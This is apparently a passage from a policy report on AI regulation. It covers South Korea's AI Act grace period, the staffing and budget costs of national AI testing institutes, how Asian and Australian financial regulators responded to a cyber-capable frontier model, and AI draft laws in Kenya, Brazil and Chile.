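The Act also lacks a channel for reporting serious incidents to the government, though in mid-2026 the ministry was consulting on a notice that may partly fill this gap for high-performance AI. The only Korean reporting rule that Schwab and colleagues found was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the Act obliges developers to evaluate their models. They count Article 30 as one of only two binding provisions in twenty jurisdictions that apply to a model's developer, but write elsewhere that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty.

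### The first year without fines

The ministry published the draft decree for comment on 12 November 2025, ten weeks before the Act took effect. Companies asked it to suspend the duties. It refused in late December but promised not to fine anyone for a while (Yoo 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The decree and several sub-rules came into force on the same day as the Act, and a support desk for businesses opened alongside them (Yoo 2026).

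For at least a year, the ministry will generally not fine companies or open fact-finding investigations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists the exceptions as cases involving deaths, human rights violations or damage to the nation. If the ministry keeps to this, it will not fine companies outside those cases before 22 January 2027.

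*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, argues that the government used the decree to delay the law and narrow its reach. It quotes ministry documents that describe the grace period as having an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The government also changed the name of the Act's central oversight body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which the article takes as a sign that growth now comes before oversight.

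I think this criticism is about half right, because the delay is real but there was a good reason for it. The Act was vague about who had to do what, and IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* credits the decree and the ministry's guidelines with clearing up much of that. Companies had only a short time to study them, and fining a firm in February for misreading a rule from January would have been hard to defend. This explains a pause in fines much better than a pause in investigations. Investigations show a ministry what companies are doing and teach its staff to read a developer's risk assessment. By putting off both fines and investigations, the ministry may reach 2027 with no experience of enforcing the law.

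The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, a tiny fraction of what the European AI Office can impose. For a company the size of Google, the damage to its reputation from a Korean order, or the threat of losing government customers, will matter far more than the fine.

The first results are therefore mostly rules, including a decree, guidelines and a draft notice, along with a support desk. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* concluded that, after nearly 13 months of preparation, "numerous implementation challenges remain". Fifty more specialists at the ministry would not have changed much in 2026, because the government had told the ministry to act against companies only in the worst cases. The obstacle was a lack of political will, which may have hidden a shortage of staff.

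### Knowledge first or powers first

The people who test AI models in Canada and South Korea have no power to act on the results. A different body has that power in South Korea, and nobody has it in Canada. Schwab and colleagues found the same split almost everywhere. They recorded 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI across twenty jurisdictions, and only 31 were created specifically for AI. Four of the 31 have enforcement powers: the European AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill.

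Of the 144 bodies, 48 percent can enforce rules, which implies that nearly three in five of the older bodies can, compared with about one in eight of the new ones. Governments have put their AI specialists in new bodies and left enforcement powers with the ministries and regulators that already had them.

Setting up an institute before passing a law may be the right order, because a government needs knowledge before it can write good rules. The compute thresholds are decent evidence for this. The EU and South Korea both wanted to single out dangerous models, but nobody had an agreed measure of danger, so they used the amount of computing used in training, which is easy to count, and set thresholds ten times apart. An institute that can measure how much help a model gives an amateur attacker would let lawmakers write a rule about that instead. Developers may also be more open with testers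 who cannot punish them, which is how the British institute gets to see models before their release.

The other reading is that testing without powers changes little, because developers can ignore the results. Nothing forces a government that has started testing to follow it with binding rules. The British institute dates from 2023 and still had no enforcement powers in July 2026. Canada's strategy gives its institute more money but does not specify what kind of finding would lead to a rule. If an evaluation next year showed that a model could plan an attack on a power grid, the institute could still only publish a report and contact the developer.

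The second reading seems to me the stronger one about developers, but too pessimistic about everything else. An institute can be useful to its own government without legal power. If Canadian testers find that a new model is good at breaking into a type of software that hospitals use, they can warn the national cybersecurity centre the same afternoon, without the developer's consent, and the hospitals can start updating. The institute cannot get the release delayed, so the hospitals have to update quickly.

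South Korea's record also weakens the idea that a law would have solved Canada's problem. The Korean government wrote the rules first and then gave companies a one-year grace period. The EU gave its AI Office testers and powers together, but the unit that evaluates models ended up with 36 people. Each place lacks something different, which suggests that the order in which a government introduces testers and powers matters less than whether it eventually funds both.

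### What a testing team costs

Model testing has a large fixed cost. The work of finding out whether a model can help build a weapon is the same whether the country that wants to know has five million people or fifty million. Suppose that a competent team needs 40 specialists, enough to cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, loss of control and safeguards with some engineers to run the tests, and that each costs €120,000 a year including pension and social insurance. The wage bill is then

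40 × €120,000 = €4.8 million a year.

The cost figures here are assumptions, chosen to be roughly realistic. An AI safety institute's team needs computers to run models that developers publish for download, and it has to pay for access to other models. A budget of €4.8 million comes to €0.96 a head in a country of five million and about €0.10 in a country of fifty million.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
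|---|---|---|
| Staff | 40 people at €120,000 | €4.8 million |
| Computing | 64 rented AI chips running all year at €2.50 an hour each | €1.4 million |
| Model access | 12 models, 5,000 test runs on each, 2 million tokens a run, €5 per million tokens | €0.6 million |
| Total | | €6.8 million |

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and developers charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. With these additions, the cost is €1.36 per person in the small country and €0.14 in the large one. I left out secure premises, managers and lawyers, which would raise the total. A tester who trains models rather than just using them would need far more computing.

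The small country pays ten times as much per person as the large one, but that is still only about €1.36 each. A European government with five million citizens typically spends at least €50 billion a year, and €6.8 million is about one seven-thousandth of that. The fixed cost is therefore a weak excuse for a finance ministry, but a small country might struggle to find the team. It needs forty specialists, or eight per million people, against fewer than one per million in the large country, and its universities, banks and cybersecurity firms compete for the same people.

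Real budgets vary widely around these numbers. The Canadian figures below use a rate of C$1.60 to the euro. The British figure is the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget in 2025, roughly £66 million.

| Institute | Budget per year | Per head |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, original funding | C$10 million (about €6 million) | €0.15 |
| Canada, if the new C$50 million also lasts five years | C$20 million (about €12.5 million) | €0.30 |
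| United Kingdom, 2025 | £66 million (about €76 million) | €1.10 |

Canada's original budget is close to the €6.8 million in the example, but the institute does not spend most of it on a testing team. If CIFAR's C$27 million comes out of that budget, C$4.6 million a year is left for everything else, including the policy office. That would pay for 24 people at €120,000 each, with nothing left for computers.

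The British institute costs about twelve times as much as the Canadian one did under its original budget. Britain has only about 1.7 times as many people, so most of the difference is a spending choice. A country of five million that spent as much per resident as Britain would have about €5.5 million a year. That would pay the 40 specialists and leave a little for computing, so a determined small country could afford a thin team. On the same assumptions, South Korea's plan for about 30 staff would cost €3.6 million a year in wages, or €0.07 per resident.

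### Competing with AI companies for staff

The €120,000 assumption is the most likely to be wrong. That is good pay in most European civil services but low in the job market for people who can test frontier models. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, far above ordinary civil service pay for comparable work. Leading American AI companies advertised research jobs at base salaries above $300,000 (about €260,000), plus shares.

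If a government had to match just the base salary, the 40 specialists would cost 40 × €260,000 = €10.4 million instead of €4.8 million. Computing and model access would bring the total to €12.4 million, which is still affordable at about €2.50 a head in the country of five million. But few governments could pay a 28-year-old engineer more than the prime minister, and the public pay rules that Spain's AI agency must follow exist partly to prevent this. Shares are even harder to match, because a government has nothing to offer in their place.

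Unlike companies, institutes can offer their staff access to models from several developers, the freedom to publish what they find, and work they think matters. The British institute's hiring shows that this is enough to attract some people, but it is probably not enough to keep them for long. A team of 40 has to hire ten people a year if specialists stay four years on average, and twenty if they stay two. A large country with a dozen good computer science departments might manage twenty, but a small one would be training people for the AI companies, much as several European data protection authorities trained IT experts and then lost them to private firms.

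Canada's arrangement with CIFAR avoids part of this problem because professors who take grants for safety research keep their university jobs and don't have to accept civil service salaries. Canada can draw on three national AI research institutes, and the strategy includes more money for CIFAR's research chairs and faster entry for skilled workers (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). But grant-holders choose their own questions and work to an academic timetable, so research grants don't give the government someone whose job is to examine a worrying model within a day of its release.

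The staff exchanges that Canada and Britain are exploring could help with this if Canadian evaluators spent some months on a team that tests unreleased models and then came home. But the best of them might stay in London, where the pay is better and the institute is larger.

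## Spring 2026: how regulators in Asia and Australia responded to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. It gave the model only to selected organisations, mostly American, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Governments elsewhere had received the kind of warning they might hope to get from their own AI safety institutes, but it came from the developer, and hardly any of those governments could examine the model.

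### Why faster discovery matters

Publishing a fix for a software flaw also shows attackers where the flaw is, but defenders stay safe if they install the fix before anyone builds a working attack. Singapore's digital ministry told parliament on 5 May that AI could take hours, sometimes minutes, to find flaws that had once taken expert teams weeks, and that attackers could now exploit them before routine updates fixed them (MDDI, 2026).

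Suppose an organisation installs updates every *T* days and attackers need *t* days to exploit a newly published flaw. If flaws appear at random times, each one stays open to attack for an average of

(*T* − *t*)² / 2*T* days.

With monthly updates and attackers who need three weeks, that is (30 − 21)² / 60, or about 1.4 days. If attackers need only one day, it rises to 14 days. Weekly updates would then cut it to 2.6 days. The formula optimistically assumes that a fix exists from the first day and that installing it breaks nothing, but it shows why nearly every regulator in the region asked for faster updates.

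### What the authorities issued

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) responded within eight days with its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), which gives general advice to organisations and does not name Mythos. On the same day, according to The Korea Times (2026), South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) held an emergency meeting with the country's other financial security bodies and firms' security chiefs. Two days later the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, sent an advisory to all financial institutions. According to a summary by the compliance firm Waystone, *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026), MAS acted because of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive security work.

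The others took longer. On 30 April, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) wrote to all the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. Japan's ministries adopted a joint package, Project YATA-Shield, in mid-May (Sakamaki, 2026, *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*). The FSC set out its main measures in *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026). The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) sent banks its circular, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), on 2 June. Hong Kong is a Chinese territory but runs its own financial supervision. MAS then went further in July, as its managing director, Chia (2026), explained in *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026*.

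| Date | Instrument | Addressees | Main demands | Did it bind them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Advisory from Singapore's CSA | Organisations in general | Fix serious flaws in internet-facing systems, require stronger log-ins, take exposed test systems offline | No |
| 17 April | MAS advisory | All financial institutions in Singapore | Install updates faster, use AI to look for flaws | No |
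| 30 April | Letter from Australia's APRA | All firms it supervises | Faster updates, broader security testing, boards that understand AI | No new duties, but existing standards apply |
| 18 May | Japan's Project YATA-Shield | Infrastructure operators, government agencies, software vendors | Fix flaws promptly according to risk, build layered defences, prepare for incidents | No |
| 22 May | South Korea's FSC eases network rules | 49 large financial firms | Add substitute safeguards, report test findings | Only firms that opt in |
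| 2 June | Circular from HKMA | All banks in Hong Kong | Reassess defences, suppliers, recovery plans and backups | Expectations under existing rules |
| 1 July | MAS requirement | Key financial institutions in Singapore | Use AI to simulate attacks on critical internet-facing systems | Yes |

The July step in Singapore is the only measure in the table that imposed a new duty on firms whether or not they volunteered. APRA announced along with its letter that it was "not proposing to introduce additional requirements at this stage". SAPinsider, a trade publication for users of SAP's business software, therefore overstated the measures in Singapore, India, Japan, Hong Kong and Australia when it described them as "binding AI cybersecurity deadlines".

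A supervisor's letter can have more force than the words "not binding" suggest. Australian banks already have to meet APRA's standard on information security, and APRA warned that it would take stronger action, including enforcement where appropriate, against firms that manage AI risks badly. A bank that ignored the letter would have trouble defending itself after a breach. Hong Kong's securities regulator issued a parallel circular to licensed firms on the same day as the banking regulator, according to Mondo Visione's *Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission Urges Licensed Firms To Guard Against* (2026). SAPinsider reports that India's central bank gave banks and payment companies until 30 June to produce board-approved assessments of their gaps, and that Japan's financial regulator and central bank gave firms about a month to act on a joint request. Japanese companies tend to read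 ministry guidance as an order, so a request with a deadline probably comes close to a rule there.

Under one unusual item in the Japanese request, financial institutions had to prepare to shut down priority services themselves if necessary to contain an attack. A bank needs to decide in advance who can order a shutdown, because closing its payment system for an hour could do more damage than many attacks.

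### Why financial supervisors moved quickly

The HKMA addressed its circular to the chief executive of every bank in the territory. Sending it required a current list of banks, a channel that chief executives read, a legal mandate over banks' computer security and staff who could write about the subject, all of which the HKMA had before April. A ministry that wanted to send an equivalent letter to every private clinic, logistics company or water supplier might first have to identify them.

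HKMA's *Joint Circular on the Cross-Sectoral Cyber Mapping Exercise* (2026) describes a map of the business and technology links among more than 50 financial firms, which four Hong Kong regulators completed in March, before Anthropic's announcement. The regulators found no major source of systemic risk that they had not already known about, but many firms used similar network equipment and similar tools for monitoring security and controlling administrators' access. If an AI model found a serious flaw in one of those products, the regulators could filter the map to see which firms to call first. The map will become less accurate over time, and they do not expect to start the next one until 2027 or 2028.

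APRA had a similar head start. In late 2025 it had examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds used AI, and most of its April letter reports what it found. Boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations, internal auditors often lacked the skills to examine AI, and updates were too slow for the changing threat. Only one short passage is about Mythos. The earlier work allowed APRA to write within about three weeks, and it would probably have sent some version of the letter without Mythos.

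This fits Schwab and colleagues' finding that duties under AI rules tend to come from institutions that already regulated the same firms for other reasons. Their data cover rules on AI itself, however, whereas most of the spring circulars told banks how to protect themselves against somebody else's AI, which is ordinary cybersecurity supervision made more urgent. The finding explains why regulators already had a channel to the banks, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they could govern a frontier model.

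Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, gave a different reason for putting finance first. After meeting the governor of the central bank and the heads of the three largest banks and the stock exchange operator on 24 April, Katayama told journalists that financial firms are so closely connected, and process transactions so fast, that an attack on one can quickly unsettle markets and confidence in a way that other industries do not face (Financial Services Agency [FSA], 2026). Katayama also mentioned recent discussions at the G7, the G20 and the International Monetary Fund. Finance ministers meet each other more often than health ministers or water regulators do, so some of the speed of the financial response may come from international attention rather than from supervisors' own capacity.

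In Singapore, too, the first advisory came from a cybersecurity agency. The Cyber Security Agency (CSA) issued it two days before the financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its own. Both had a mandate and a list of organisations to write to. It also helped that the danger was a cyberattack, which banks and their supervisors deal with every week. If Anthropic had announced a model unusually good at designing pathogens, the same supervisors would have had little to add, and health ministries and laboratory inspectors would have had to do the work.

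### Working without the model

MDDI acknowledged that the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did, and said that "without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves". The government relied on published evaluations, threat intelligence and its contacts with the AI companies, and worked with partners who had access. The HKMA similarly attributed its account of the danger to AI firms and research institutes.

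The two governments read those accounts differently. The HKMA thought the new models "could mark a step change" in cyber risk, while MDDI called Mythos part of a continuum, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already showed comparable ability and was more widely available. Neither could settle the question by testing Mythos. Both still gave similar advice, including faster updates, a review of existing defences and tested recovery plans, because it holds under either reading.

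Lack of access therefore did little harm to the first round of advice. The law firm Ashurst notes that Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, told firms in its own letter of 8 May not to wait for advanced AI tools before improving their security. Access matters more for the next step, deciding which systems to fix first when there are too many flaws to fix at once. A government that can't run the model on its own software to see which flaws it finds has to guess from what the developer found in other people's software.

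Some governments did gain access to Mythos. Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026) reported on 22 May that the Japanese government and companies would receive access within two weeks. According to SAPinsider, South Korea's internet security agency joined Project Glasswing on 3 June. The American export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 came later that month. In July MDDI (2026) told parliament that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access "for the foreseeable future". It planned to keep several suppliers and make the most of the models it could still use, which it said were good enough for most purposes.

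### Did firms change anything?

By autumn, tests, exercises and industry meetings had produced some evidence of whether firms were acting on the advice.

South Korea went furthest in testing. Its network separation rules require financial firms to keep internal systems cut off from outside networks, which also kept them from using advanced AI models over the internet to look for flaws. In May the FSC offered one-year exemptions to firms with at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 regular staff. Experts would check each applicant's security first, and exempted firms had to report what they learned. The FSC planned to admit about ten firms by July, another ten to twenty by September and the rest by the end of the year.

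Financial News' *FSC Eases Eligibility for Second Test* (2026) reports the interim results from September. The AI tools worked through several million to tens of millions of lines of code within hours, and results did not depend on the user's experience. If that holds up, the tools could help organisations with few specialists, at least in finding flaws. The regulators thought the flaws found were unlikely to lead to immediate breaches because the firms had other layers of defence. The published account does not give the number of flaws found or fixed.

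For the second round, the FSC lowered the thresholds to 2 trillion won and 300 staff and admitted payment companies, which raised the number of eligible firms from 49 to 75. It would still select no more than 15, so at most 25 firms would have run the tests after two rounds. Because the FSC chose large firms first, the best evidence comes from the companies that least need help. The FSC promised to share the lessons with all other firms, and a security institute for the sector was to check up to 17 firms that had not applied.

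In July the FSC dealt with a second obstacle to the fast updates it was demanding, since banks could be penalized if an update took down their apps. According to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on responding to AI-related financial cyber threats* (2026), the commission approved immunity for outages that result from AI security testing and from updates. It had already attached conditions to the idea in May, including prompt restoration and protection for customers.

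South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects the firms, also doubled its unannounced attack exercises from one to two a year. Hired hackers attack without telling the firms when or where, according to Asia Business Daily's *FSS Expands Blind Penetration Testing for Financial Sector to Twice a Year*. These exercises are stronger evidence than a meeting because they test whether a firm notices an attack. The supervisor cited recent breaches as well as AI, so Mythos was not the only reason for the increase. The exercise's new "AI red teaming" tries to make firms' own customer-facing AI services leak information or misbehave. It does not test a bank's defences against a Mythos-like attacker.

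Under Singapore's July requirement, key firms must use advanced AI models to search, as criminals would, for ways to disrupt critical services or reach sensitive customer data. Chia said that MAS would share the lessons with the industry and would soon ask key firms for full assessments and action plans. Chia also acknowledged that the volume of repairs had become very hard for system owners, including financial firms, to handle. A taskforce of MAS, the three big local banks, the stock exchange and payment operators had been meeting since May, according to MAS and the banks' association (MAS and ABS, 2026). Its tasks include testing AI security tools and writing guidance.

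Australia consulted most widely but has the weakest evidence of change. In June and July the two financial regulators held nine roundtables with more than 380 organisations. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) reports that the participants' main message was the need to move from awareness of the risk to action. Participants said Anthropic's announcement had caught their boards' attention, but that few firms had defensive AI that was well governed and worked at scale. The participants were probably more interested in the subject than those who stayed away, so the rest of the sector may be further behind. Some larger firms later held practical workshops for smaller ones.

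Hong Kong had yet to carry out most of its follow-up. *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks* (Murdoch and Ngui, 2026) reported in April that the HKMA was about to introduce a new framework for the threat. In June, a working group with the banks was still developing the testing framework, with a trial at selected banks planned for late 2026. The HKMA also set up a taskforce to spread information, partly because it worried that some institutions would hear about developments abroad later than others.

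New software flaws are appearing so fast that there is little time for any of this. On 9 September South Korea's supervisor again called in the security chiefs of 16 major firms and industry associations. According to Financial News (2026), it told them that the American standards agency NIST had disclosed 35,872 new flaws in the first half of the year, 51.6 percent more than a year earlier and nearly 200 a day. Most will not affect a given bank, but its staff have to work out which ones do.

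### Singapore's advantages

Singapore has about six million people and no frontier developer, and in May it had no access to the model. It still went from announcement to a binding requirement in 85 days, which is the best evidence in the region that a small state can act on such a warning.

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) was unusually well placed to respond. It sits in the Prime Minister's Office, and one minister, Josephine Teo, is responsible for both digital policy and cybersecurity. Under the Cybersecurity Act, the agency can direct the owners of critical computer systems. On 5 May it wrote to the boards and senior leaders of all these owners, asking them to review their risks in light of AI. The agency also had relevant experience. CSA (2026) describes a 2025 exercise with close to 500 participants, including infrastructure owners in 11 sectors. It also describes the country's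 largest coordinated cyber response, which followed attempts by a group known as UNC3886 to break into all four of Singapore's main telecoms operators.

In July Singapore announced a revised code of practice for critical infrastructure, the first update since 2022. According to Computer Weekly's *Singapore to hold CII boards accountable as AI reshapes OT threat landscape*, boards will have to answer directly for cyber resilience, keep a documented plan and review it at least once a year. This extends binding duties well beyond the banks. Mythos probably strengthened a reform already under way, since a code like this takes time to write and the telecoms attacks were a large part of the background.

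Other small states cannot copy this quickly. Singapore's banks and fund managers serve much of Asia, which gives MAS both a reason for closer supervision than an average country of six million would need and an industry to support it. Singapore also has no regional governments to consult. A state of the same size with a modest financial sector and a three-person cybersecurity office could have adapted and published CSA's April advisory within a week, since much of it is standard good practice. It would have had far more trouble with the July requirement, which takes staff who can judge whether a bank ran a serious test.

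### Sectors without a strong supervisor

Japan's plan, Project YATA-Shield ("Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI"), starts with the financial sector and later extends to other fields, according to slides from the health ministry (MHLW), *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*. The slides also list training, support from the country's AI safety institute and requests to software vendors. They are evidence that the warning reached a cybersecurity office inside the health ministry, but neither they nor the report *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* shows whether hospital systems administrators then updated anything.

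South Korea tried instead to get security information to more companies. On 29 May, according to SAPinsider, the science ministry gave the internet security agency a central role in managing software flaws, covering sectors such as health care and energy, and set up a route for sending information about flaws and fixes to 28,000 companies. This solves the problem of reaching companies, but each must still make its own repairs, and no supervisor will check them.

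Small firms have the least capacity to respond. MDDI told parliament that many have no security chief or even a dedicated IT team. Singapore pays up to 70 percent of the cost of outside security advisers for eligible small firms. More than 800 organisations had earned its basic security certificate by early 2026, a small number in an economy with several hundred thousand businesses. Ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment, already hit smaller firms disproportionately before Mythos. Singapore had 165 reported cases in 2025.

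Factories, power plants and water utilities also cannot always follow the standard advice to update faster. Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, told the Singapore forum in July that 26 percent of the warnings about flaws in such systems came with no fix or workaround. Its chief executive has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious, but the company also documented an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker, who had no knowledge of industrial systems, used commercial AI tools to get through the office network and find a server linked to the plant's controls, but the attempt on the controls failed.

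## Kenya, Brazil and Chile: ambitious draft laws and existing institutions

Bank supervisors in Singapore and Hong Kong could act on the Mythos warning because they already had staff, legal powers and a list of firms to write to. Kenya, Brazil and Chile have each drafted a general AI law that would create much of this capacity for the whole economy. Schwab and colleagues note that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Kenya's draft rules are among the toughest in their sample, but the country has the lowest score on the composite index they used to check the sample, 3.42 against 8.15 for France, the highest. The index covers factors such as economic weight, computing resources and diplomacy, so it is a poor guide to the quality of a civil service, but Kenya's low score still raises the question of who would enforce the draft rules.

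### Isomorphic mimicry

The development scholars Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for when a government copies the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere without acquiring its function. The term draws on biology, where some harmless snakes avoid predators by looking like venomous ones. A government can benefit similarly from a modern-looking law, because donors and investors approve of it and few of them later check whether any inspections took place. The three scholars also warn of "premature load bearing", which means giving a new institution so many tasks that it fails before it has had time to develop.

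The idea of mimicry is easy to overuse. Legislators have to pass a law before a regulator can hire staff under it, so a critic could call any new regulator mimicry. A fair test is whether the law has funding and staff, and then whether it has changed anyone's behavior, with a few years allowed for both.

### Kenya's bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill appeared in February 2026. According to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), an AI commissioner would sort systems into four classes of risk, from "unacceptable" to "minimal". The high-risk class would cover systems used in health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration, which is most of the Kenyan economy. Anyone who provides or deploys such a system would have to:

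- assess its risks and its effects on human rights before deployment, and reduce those risks
- make its decisions traceable and explainable
- keep its data sets and documentation
- protect it against cyberattack

Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office* reports that providers would have to keep inputs and outputs for five years. Where AI affects employment, they would also have to estimate how many jobs might be lost and help with retraining.

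Deploying a high-risk system without the assessment would be a crime, with a fine of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000), up to two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew of the offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty. These penalties would fall on the wrong companies, because they could close a Nairobi start-up but would barely affect a company the size of Google, whose directors live far from any Kenyan court.

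The bill would do little about frontier AI as such. Parliament's digest contains no separate rules for general-purpose models and no duty to report serious incidents, and a system's class depends mainly on where people use it. A model that could help someone attack a power grid would come under the law only through the products built on it. The commissioner could demand information from providers, though a developer with no office in Kenya could refuse. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) reports that this power would extend to training data.

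The commissioner's list of tasks has fifteen specific entries (the public register of high-risk systems appears twice), including audits, complaints, codes of practice, a sandbox, research and a nationwide AI literacy programme. The digest gives no estimate of staff or cost. Funding would come from the National Assembly, grants and the office's own earnings. This looks very much like premature load bearing, although one clause could reduce the load by letting the commissioner delegate powers to existing regulators.

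The clause would help with lending apps, for example. A briefing from the University of Nairobi (2026) describes how these apps score borrowers from their transaction histories, social networks and phone data. The central bank's 2022 rules mention algorithmic lending but do not regulate how the algorithms decide. The bill would regulate those decisions, and the central bank already licenses the lenders.

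The commissioner's office does not exist and probably won't for some time. The Senate's technology committee was due to report on the bill by 2 May. In mid-October, Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported that the committee had rejected it because the penalties were too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, reported that the committee wanted the Senate to drop the bill and delay AI legislation. The committee can only recommend this, but a bill it opposes is unlikely to pass, and according to Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* this one would also need the National Assembly's approval. Work on a national policy began in November 2025, according to CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore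 University in Nairobi. CIPIT also notes that an earlier Robotics and AI Society Bill failed.

### Kenya's data protection office

For now, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner carries out most of the work closest to AI supervision. The best evidence on its capacity is the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*, which contains the Commissioner's office's accounts and self-reported performance figures for the year to June 2025.

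The office had 860.3 million shillings that year (about $6.7 million) and spent 99.9 percent of it. It received 2,071 complaints and resolved 1,988. It recruited for twelve posts. One three-day training event reached 73 staff, which is a rough minimum for the office's size. The office carried out about 46 audits and inspections, roughly one for every 150 of the 6,965 organisations it registered that year. It missed its audit target partly because some private companies could not pay the accredited auditors. The money for its public awareness programme ran out after 22 of Kenya's 47 counties.

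The narrative gives 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices for the year, but the performance table gives 16 and 20. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports a total of 20 penalty notices since the law began, as of January, so seven seems more likely for a single year.

The office listed AI as a regulatory risk because the law might not cover it, and staff retention as another because companies want the same experts. European data protection authorities have the same problem even with much larger budgets. The office's plan for 2025–2029 would cost 12.64 billion shillings (Kenya News Agency, 2025), or about 2.5 billion a year, nearly three times what it had in 2024–25. Vellum's *Kenya’s Plan to Tighten Data Protection Compliance Unveiled in ODPC’s 2025–2029 Strategy* puts the funding gap at 3.675 billion shillings. The commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, said the available money was shrinking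 and the office would look for project funding.

The data protection office's budget was equivalent to about €5.7 million, less than the €6.8 million estimated earlier for a 40-person model-testing team in a country of any size. Kenyan salaries are lower, but about €2 million of that estimate is for rented chips and model access, which cost the same in Nairobi as in Helsinki. Those alone would take more than a third of the office's budget. Kenya is therefore unlikely to have a regulator that tests frontier models itself soon, and its membership of the international network of AI safety institutes is a more realistic source of test results.

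Kenya can enforce its existing law against a foreign technology company that operates in the country. In August 2023 the government suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scanned people's irises and paid them in cryptocurrency. In May 2025 the High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected, under the data commissioner's supervision. Unlike Worldcoin, which had to scan people in person, a chatbot maker can serve Kenyans entirely over the internet.

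### Brazil's bill and its courts

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed a short AI bill in 2021. Critics found it too thin, and the Senate asked a commission of jurists to draft a new one. Their draft became bill 2338 of 2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber. If deputies change the text, it has to return to the Senate.

The bill has taken years largely because it settles so many disputes at once, rather than because of a shortage of officials. It would make AI developers pay for copyrighted works used in training, which set musicians and publishers against technology companies. Senators also argued over whether the systems that choose what people see on social media should count as high-risk, and took them off the list before the vote. Under the constitution, only the president may propose laws that create executive bodies or give them new duties. Because this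 bill came from a senator, the government sent Congress a separate bill in December 2025 to set up the supervisory system. General elections in October 2026 then left deputies little time.

The data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate the system while sector regulators kept their own fields, an arrangement similar to the Dutch plan. The ANPD has already been growing ahead of the AI law. In September 2025, when Congress gave it a new law on children's online safety to enforce, the government made it a full regulatory agency with provision for 200 specialist posts. It had already shown that it could act on AI in July 2024, when it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to tell users more and make it easier to object.

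Brazil's courts have gone furthest. Schwab and colleagues' mapping includes Resolution 615 of 2025, a binding set of rules from the National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration. The resolution requires human review of what AI systems produce, sorts the systems by risk and bans some uses, such as predicting from a person's character whether they will commit a crime. A national committee supervises it. The Council could act quickly because it was regulating judges and software under its own authority and did not need Congress.

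Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, runs elections, writes the detailed rules for them and judges violations. Before the 2024 municipal elections, it banned deepfakes in campaigning and required labels on other AI-made content. A candidate who breaks the deepfake ban can lose their place on the ballot or, if elected, their seat.

Brazil therefore passes the mimicry test fairly easily for these rules, because each came from an institution that could already enforce it. However, the rules cover courtrooms and election campaigns. A judge who checks an AI summary of a case file does not learn whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon, and nobody at the TSE is responsible for finding out. The general bill does contain duties for general-purpose systems. These would be new work for the ANPD, and they are where mimicry is most likely.

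### Chile's consumer agency

Chile's AI bill also borrows the EU's risk classes. It would give enforcement to a new data protection agency created by a December 2024 law. The bill is still before Congress but has little political support.

Meanwhile the consumer agency, SERNAC, used its existing powers to issue a circular in 2022 on how consumer law applies to AI. SERNAC's interpretations bind only its own officials, but a company that ignores them can expect a complaint or lawsuit based on them. A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that commercial chatbots began to identify themselves as chatbots after the agency recommended transparency about AI.

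This is one expert's recollection, and other explanations are possible. Many Chilean companies buy their chatbots from foreign suppliers, which may have added a notice for every market. But the account is plausible, because identifying a chatbot takes one line of text and refusing looks bad. The agency did not have to test anything or hire an engineer. The same method would not work for a request that cost a developer significant money, such as delaying a release.

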